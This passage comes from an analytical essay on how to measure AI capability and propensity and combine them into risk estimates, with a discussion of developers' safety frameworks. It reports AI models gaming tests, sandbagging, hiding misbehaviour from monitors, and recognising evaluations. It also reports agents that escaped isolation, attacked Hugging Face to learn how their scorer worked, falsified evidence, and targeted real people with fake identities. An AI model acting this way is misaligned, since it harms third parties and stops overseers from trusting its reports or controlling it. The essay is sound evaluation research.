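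Testers could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, so that the model had to solve them or fail. This would be better than any scoring rule, but testers can only close loopholes they have found. Cheating that nobody detects counts as success under all three rules. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could get a different time horizon from the same model.

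METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. From these, it concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks. This seems reasonable, but the other benchmarks may also contain loopholes, and a trend across earlier models can't show that a new one is exceptional.

Scoring rules can also change how models rank, because some models cheat much more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan on "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without completing the task. Over 25 scenarios in late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. If these rates held in a capability evaluation,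 counting cheating as failure would hardly affect Astra's score, but Gemini would fail more than half its attempts.

### How ability gets into a propensity score

A model can show a harmful tendency only if it notices an opportunity and knows how to use it. This is true even with Sehwag and colleagues' simulated tools, because the model still has to understand what the tools are for.

Capability can also lower a propensity score, because a very capable model may be able to hide what it does. Three generations of a model could have the same tendency to deceive but differ in capability. The first might not be capable enough to deceive anyone, the second might deceive people but leave evidence, and the third might deceive people without leaving any. Testers who count the deceptions they can confirm would record a low rate, then a high one, then a low one again.

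METR noted in its assessment of Sol that the model had some overt undesirable propensities, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

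The reassurance is limited, because OpenAI could catch clumsy concealment and still miss skilful concealment. METR acknowledges that ordinary pre-release tests can't establish whether models are becoming better behaved or better at hiding bad behaviour, and says that finding out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### How often do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness makes both kinds of score harder to interpret, and recent models show more of it. The 20.6% that Hobbhahn reported for experimental models in 2025 is no longer high. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more than earlier models. Anthropic also reported significant rates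 for Claude Mythos 5, which didn't always put its awareness into words. Later that year, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Figures for evaluation awareness don't all belong on one chart, because they measure different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the share of audit transcripts in which Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A model that often says it is probably in a test can still score low on this measure if those remarks don't affect what it does.

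Evaluation awareness can be a capability or a propensity. Li and colleagues distinguish between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to think about whether it is being tested and act on the answer. They measured the ability by showing 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asking which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

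Even this measurement depends on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so a model might seem less aware than another only because the questions suited it less well. The real-use transcripts also came from several AI models, and differences between those models accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues therefore chose questions separately for each model and adjusted for which model had produced each transcript.

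Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it is aware of the test. Li and colleagues cite research in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but didn't clearly behave as if they were unaware of it.

### What awareness does to a low measured rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs. It recognises the test in 80% of runs and never misbehaves in those, so its rate in the other 20% is 5%. If the model mistakes real work for a test only 10% of the time, its rate in real work should be 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%, more than four times the measured rate. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero, and we would have no basis for estimating the real one.

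This calculation assumes that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but an OpenAI study found the opposite pattern. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it examined behaved worse in a safety test than in comparable real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the test was about respecting warnings and that the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The models said they thought they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of tests, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

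How a model interpreted the test's purpose mattered most. According to Infobae, models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions. A model that expects a trick may treat a genuine warning as part of it, which would explain the gap.

These figures alone could reflect a difference in ability, since a model that understands the situation better may both guess the purpose and respond well. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also ran an experiment. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose substantially raised their success rate, and the wrong purpose lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect behaviour. The comparison with real use is less secure because the researchers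 could only approximately match the test cases to real ones, and they studied one safety test and six models.

So awareness can make a measured rate too low or too high, and knowing how often awareness occurs isn't enough to correct the rate. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the 43% figure should raise or lower their opinion of the model, or by how much.

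When a model often recognises that it is being tested, the test can also become useless for some purposes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced awareness of being tested too often for the evaluator to trust the tests. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra's reward-hacking rate of 0.8% could mean that the model rarely cheats, or that it behaves well when it recognises a test.

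### Training a model to show its ability

Hubinger proposes countering sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on the task being tested. This assumes that the training brings out an ability the model already had instead of teaching it a new one. Suppose a model's score rises from 20% to 70% after it trains on 5,000 solved problems. It might have been holding back, or it might have learned from the problems. The same rise after ten examples would be much stronger evidence that it had been holding back, since it can't learn much from ten examples. Testers who only want to know what an attacker could get the model to do may not care about the difference, because an attacker could train it too.

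The testers also need correct solutions, or at least a way to recognise them, which they may not have for abilities beyond those of humans. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* raises another difficulty: a model with several half-developed skills might pick up what it lacks from information in its prompt. Training on each skill separately could miss that.

Testing a helpful-only model requires a different assumption, that the developer changed the model's willingness without changing its skills. The model may still sandbag for reasons unrelated to its safety training.

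### Estimating ability from the parts of a task

Everitt and colleagues' method doesn't require changing the model, but it can't detect low effort that is equally low on the parts and the whole. It also needs tasks made up of independent parts, such as measuring a block and planning a tower, and few real jobs divide this way. For example, fixing a large software system depends partly on remembering earlier decisions and noticing when they conflict, which no test of a single part would measure. If a model does well on the parts of such a job but badly on the whole, the cause may be the lack of an ability that only the whole job requires, rather than low effort.

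### Making the questions easy

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions to keep ability from affecting their measurements of propensity. Each question has three options. Two appeal to models with opposite tendencies, and the third is either irrelevant or clearly worse, so no strongly biased model should choose it.

For example, testers could add a green pot with $5 to the choice between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $200. If a model often takes the green one, it probably hasn't understood the question, and its answers are poor evidence of whether it prefers red or blue.

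Easy questions work well for measuring preferences that are easy to act on. Using them to measure a tendency toward deception or sabotage assumes that the tendency is the same whether the act is easy or hard. But a model might tell an obvious lie because little is at stake and still not plan an elaborate fraud, or it might avoid crude lies because it expects to get caught and attempt only sophisticated ones. An easy question may also look more like a test than real work does, so evaluation awareness could again affect the results.

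### Looking inside the model

Evidence from a model's internal activations could help because it doesn't depend on what the model discloses in its output. Heidari and colleagues trained probes to distinguish test prompts from real conversations in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the probe on the best layer scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

But the probes barely predicted what the models would write. Another AI model read 3,000 responses from each model to honesty-test questions and rated how clearly each response showed awareness, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The correlation between the probes and these ratings never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction in the activations.

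This could mean that models often recognise tests without mentioning it, or that the probes detect something else, such as the difference in style between a casual chat and a benchmark question. Nearly all the ratings were 0, so there was little variation for any probe to predict. Pushing the activations in the probe's "test" direction made the models express more awareness of being tested, which shows that this direction can affect what a model writes, but not that it normally does.

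Researchers can also suppress the activations associated with a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's report that doing this to Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model might therefore take part in misuse more often in real use than its tests indicated. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real use, and the original tests would then be accurate. The experiment assumes that suppressing awareness changes nothing else that matters, but under this second explanation it would also make the model worse at recognising misuse.

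### Comparing tests with real use

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with Codex records avoids some of these problems, and OpenAI has started to track the gap directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use, alongside fixed tests and audits designed to find failures. Monitoring shows what models do in real work, but much of it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. It also still mixes propensity with capability, because a less capable model may attempt harm and fail.

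Monitoring is also a slow way to measure rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one job in a million and the monitors catch half the cases, a company would have to watch 20 million jobs to find about ten cases of sabotage. Audits can find examples much faster. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that had fabricated records without telling the user. But auditors look for situations in which a model will fail, so the number of failures they find isn't an estimate of how often such failures happen in ordinary work.

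## Can the two measurements be combined into one estimate of risk?

Even perfect measurements of capability and propensity would still have to be combined somehow. CSIS calls the break-in at Hugging Face an example of significant capabilities and loss of control "multiplying risk". It gives no formula, but taking the phrase literally leads to a simple one:

expected harm = opportunities × attempt rate × success given an attempt × damage

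An opportunity is a run in which the model could do something harmful. The attempt rate is the fraction of opportunities in which it tries, and damage is the average harm from a successful attempt. Propensity evaluations are supposed to measure the attempt rate, and capability evaluations the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying these two gives the joint rate, which is how often a model attempts a harmful action unasked and completes it.

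Suppose two models each carry out 10 million runs, and every run is an opportunity.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected attempts | 10 | 1,000 |
| Success given an attempt | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected successes | 5 | 1 |

Model B misbehaves a hundred times as often as model A, but A does five times as much harm if every success is equally damaging. B's developer would also have 999 failed attempts to learn from, while A's would have only five. Ranking the models by ability gives the right order here, but it would give the wrong one if A made an attempt only once in 100 million runs, because A's expected number of successes would then be 0.05.

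Damage may be the hardest factor to estimate, since the average can depend on one very rare outcome. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $10 million. Someone who had seen ten successful attacks would probably have seen only the $1,000 kind. The formula is therefore easier to use for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

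### Rates too low to see in a test

If testers give each of these models 1,000 runs, the chance of recording no attempt is 99.9% for model A and 90% for model B, so they would probably see no attempts from either. As with the shutdown tests, 1,000 runs without an attempt leave an upper bound of about 0.3%, which would allow 30,000 attempts in 10 million runs. To lower that bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without an attempt.

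Larger tests do find rare behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including one case in which the model used a service's credentials to read private messages. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a test of 1,000 tasks would have had about an even chance of finding none.

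Developers can also search transcripts of past runs. After Claude models reached the open internet during evaluations that were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The result is reassuring if Claude can recognise such incidents reliably, but the search took place after the incidents had happened.

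To forecast unwanted behaviour before it occurs, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt will produce it, instead of recording only whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular reply even when that reply is too unlikely to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability among the prompts rises predictably as the number of prompts grows.

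As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 100 has a one-in-100-million chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10-million chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a one-in-10,000 chance. Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

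The method needs test prompts that resemble those the model will get in real use. It also seems better suited to single replies than to long agent runs, in which a model could begin the same attack in thousands of different ways. And it forecasts what a model will try to do, but not whether the attempt would succeed.

### Why the averages can't simply be multiplied

Suppose that in half of all settings, a model has a 2% attempt rate and an 80% chance of success, and that in the other half it never makes an attempt and couldn't succeed if it did. Its average attempt rate is 1% and its average chance of success is 40%, which multiply to 0.4%. But the true joint rate is half of 2% × 80%, or 0.8%. In general,

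joint rate = average attempt rate × average chance of success + covariance

The covariance is positive if the model makes more attempts in settings where it is more likely to succeed. In this example the covariance is 0.4 percentage points, so leaving it out halves the estimate.

Positive covariance is plausible because a model has to understand a system to notice an opportunity in it, and the same understanding helps it succeed. But the covariance could be negative, for instance if a model breaks rules mainly when a task is too hard for it. If all the attempts in the example occurred in settings where the model couldn't succeed, the averages would be the same but the joint rate would be zero.

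Multiplication can also count the same reluctance twice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that has strong communication skills but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. Its score on a persuasion test may already be low for that reason. Multiplying the score by a low attempt rate would then lower the estimate again.

Testers can avoid these problems by measuring the joint rate directly. They give the model a legitimate task, leave a harmful route open, and count the runs in which it takes that route and succeeds. If the joint rate changes, though, testers can't tell from it which factor is responsible. The joint rate also can't be higher than the attempt rate, so it is at least as hard to measure when attempts are rare. In 2026, however, unsanctioned attacks became common enough in hacking tests for AISI to count them.

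### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which seven models had to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code.

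The 8.2% figure is closer to an attempt rate than to a joint rate, because the most serious attempts failed and AISI found no real-world harm. A human reviewer caught the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The chance of success depended on these people's alertness as well as the model's skill, so it couldn't have been estimated from a capability score alone.

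The rate also varied greatly between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

The overall rate is more uncertain than the standard 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One unusual run can therefore raise the count in several others.

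AISI concludes that the agents did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task's intended scope to succeed, but agents sometimes did the same when they had all the instructions they needed. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but didn't specify what internet use was allowed. The 8.2% rate therefore applies to hard and sometimes faulty tasks, with open internet access and no filters, and AISI doesn't claim to know the rate under other conditions.

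### Did ability or inclination raise the rate?

AISI later tested OpenAI's models in a simulation, where an attack could succeed without hurting anyone. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. These are joint rates, and Astra's is 4.6 times Sol's.

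The rise between these two figures could come entirely from ability or entirely from inclination. If both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, so only ability differed. If both succeeded in 80% of their attempts, Astra attempted an attack in 36.5% of runs and Sol in 8%, so only inclination differed.

One way to choose between them is to look up how much better Astra is at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on short tasks and on longer scenarios. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a harder test called Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra solved it in every completed run, and Sol solved it in none. The last column of the table shows the 4.6-fold rise in the joint rate divided by the rise in ability.

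| Capability test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in ability | Rise left for inclination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% | 1.1 times | 4.4 times |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% | 1.2 times | 3.9 times |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% | 2.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | No finite ratio | Possibly none |

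So ability could explain almost none of the rise or all of it, depending on which test is used. The long scenarios are probably a better guide than the short tasks because a supply-chain attack also takes many steps. But Astra's unsanctioned activities included deceiving software developers with fake identities, and a model can be good at breaking into networks without being good at deception.

There is some direct evidence that inclination rose too. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities, including steps towards an attack as well as completed attacks, at a higher rate than the older models. Even the first step requires some ability, so this doesn't completely separate inclination from ability.

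Other evidence suggests that Astra is generally better behaved. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its alignment evaluations. In the large simulation that Socket describes, Sol had 73 serious flags to Astra's 34, although Astra searched for credentials more often. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could behave better in office work and worse when stuck on a hacking problem, and an average over thousands of easy tasks would hide the difference.

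Cheating did not simply increase with ability in earlier models either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate of rule-breaking in AISI's hacking tasks was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Astra's requests for permission make its inclination harder to judge. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra sometimes took the reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A reply of "no" might have lowered the joint rate without any change to the model. However, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet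 targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

Replaying a run from a chosen moment isolates inclination better. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic did this with the July attack on the software project. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%. Every model started from the same position, so differences in the ability to get that far can't explain the gap.

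The 83% is the attempt rate from one chosen point in a run, not the rate across all runs. If only one run in 43 reached that point, the attempts starting there would amount to about 2% of runs. Anthropic also chose the point from a run in which Mythos 5 had attacked, which probably raised that model's rate. The other models inherited a record of actions they hadn't taken, and the trading experiments by Menon and colleagues showed that such a record can change what a model does next. Still, a gap of at least 70 percentage points is strong evidence that models can differ greatly in inclination.

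AISI ran similar experiments to check whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. The attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, it agreed that it would and then went ahead.

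In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded wrongly that its targets were simulated, but it never wrongly argued that a target was real. Random confusion should produce both kinds of error, so AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model continue. AISI cautions that written reasoning isn't enough to establish what drove the model. The pattern could also come from training in which nearly every target really was simulated. Either way, giving the model correct information didn't stop the attacks.

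Inclination can also fall from one version to the next. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. A reduced ability to cause harm seems unlikely to explain the drop.

Greater ability therefore probably explains a substantial part of the difference between Sol and Astra, but the published rates can't show how much. AISI could answer most of the question by reporting how many runs the model attempted an attack in, as well as how many it completed one in.

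### What were the Hugging Face agents trying to achieve?

An estimate of risk also depends on when models make attempts, which depends on what they are trying to achieve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best evidence of these aims. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July break-in. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

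OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running several models including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. That is 58% of the agents that took part in the discussion, and between roughly 0.7% and 3.5% of all the agents launched, depending on what "tens of thousands" means. The 58% figure is more relevant to what happens once agents are in contact, and the lower figure to how often a whole batch will produce such behaviour.

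Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't actually be exploited. ExploitGym's developers had included these by accident. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score regardless. Within hours they could produce the flags, but they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag by the wrong route. They therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and METR concludes that this was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face. CSIS, writing before METR's findings, had described the purpose as obtaining test solutions. (METR understands that OpenAI hadn't actually set up the check the agents feared, so the flags they already had would have been enough.)

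This looks like strong goal-directedness towards a goal that came from the test. The agents kept going for days, divided the work and changed their approach when they saw an obstacle. They also tried to hide evidence because they expected the scorer to look for it, which served the same goal. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. None of this requires a goal that outlasts the test, such as survival or power for its own sake. But the agents weren't just following instructions, because they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

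The most puzzling behaviour is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They may have adopted the group's success as a goal. But some already believed they would be disqualified, so they had little to lose, and a general way to fool the scorer might have saved them too. Researchers could test this by offering the same choice to an agent with a solvable task and a clean record. If it also took the risk, concern for its own score would be a poor explanation.

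A commenter in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* highlights one agent that refused to take part after deciding that another agent's activity was malicious. The same discussion includes criticism of OpenAI's terms, which let the company redact non-public information. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and describes those agents as often unreliable.

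If agents break rules because their tasks are impossible, the number of opportunities in real use depends on how often people set such tasks. A benchmark with a larger share of impossible tasks than ordinary work will then overstate how often agents try to break rules in ordinary work.

Cooperation between agents is harder to fit into the formula. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so the chance of success depended on how many others were also trying. Suppose an attack needs 500 agents, and each of 1,000 agents has a 1% attempt rate. If they decide independently, about ten will try at any one time, and the attack will practically never succeed. If they all respond to the same message, so that either all join or none do, the attack will have enough participants 1% of the time. Testing the agents one by one would give an attempt rate of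 1% in both cases.

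## How do safety frameworks use capability and propensity evidence?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though their measurements of its risk are incomplete. Several have published safety frameworks, which describe the test results that will lead them to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all tie many of their safeguards to capability. They differ more in how they use evidence of propensity.

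### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new type. The third covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers systems that automate or dramatically speed up research, starting with AI research.

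Crossing a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to have stricter consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow unilaterally. Anthropic still commits to delaying highly capable models in some situations, for example if it has a significant lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

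Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has a baseline, which most capability evaluations lack. Anthropic considers what a team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a well-funded team would have a 1% chance of success with those models, 20% with the models rivals already sell, and 25% with Anthropic's newest one. The new model makes success 25 times as likely as with the 2023 models, but only 1.25 times as likely as with rivals' models. Using 2023 as the baseline keeps the threshold from becoming harder to cross as criminals get better tools elsewhere. Anthropic may still use the smaller figure to justify going ahead, but if this "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and a separate oversight body must approve the risk assessment.

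A model would cross the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress would also count, if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9 in a year, it would instead multiply it by 81.

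In July 2026, Anthropic clarified how its threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, then AI has doubled the rate, but this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress might continue at a steady rate. The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, so it may not be crossed even when AI has a large effect on the world.

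On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy allows Anthropic to count progress that it expects. A company can therefore cross a dangerous-capability threshold before any of its models has reached it in a test.

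A model can also cross a threshold without posing a high risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Evidence of propensity matters most for the third threshold. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. For example, an AI system that helps to train its successor could tamper with the training and with the tests meant to detect the tampering.

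Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that this won't happen. At first, the argument may be mostly that the systems aren't capable enough. As that becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects the argument to need other support, such as restricted access, monitoring, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage their users. Anthropic promises to describe its models' capabilities and propensities in Risk Reports every three to six months, but it doesn't set a maximum rate for any bad behaviour.

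This shift had already begun by February, when Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold. If a model crossed it, the policy at the time required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. The company judged Claude Opus 4.6 not to have crossed it, but published a report on that model's sabotage risk anyway.

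### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a Critical level. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. This is a capability in the usual sense, because someone else supplies the goal.

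OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats propensity as part of its safeguards. If a capable model might be misaligned, OpenAI can argue that the model lacks the autonomy to do serious harm, that it reliably follows instructions or human values, or that oversight and containment would stop it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, welcomes the attention to misalignment in models used internally but says the suggested safeguards are inadequate. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

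In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It lists loss of control as a risk, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't include among its three areas. But OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

Evidence of propensity became more important to OpenAI that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access. The model's persistence had given it more opportunities to do something unwanted, so a gain in capability can make a propensity more dangerous even if the attempt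 rate stays the same.

In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI had found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while using smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

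OpenAI also started monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more sophisticated automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI uses capability to decide which models to monitor, and it monitors them for signs of bad propensities.

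Constantin (2026) describes a coming rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour but hasn't committed in advance to a rate that would stop a release, and neither version 2 of the framework nor the August announcement sets a maximum.

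### Instrumental reasoning at Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also includes an approach to misalignment that the company calls exploratory. This approach applies when a model shows instrumental reasoning, which broadly means working out which actions would help achieve a goal.

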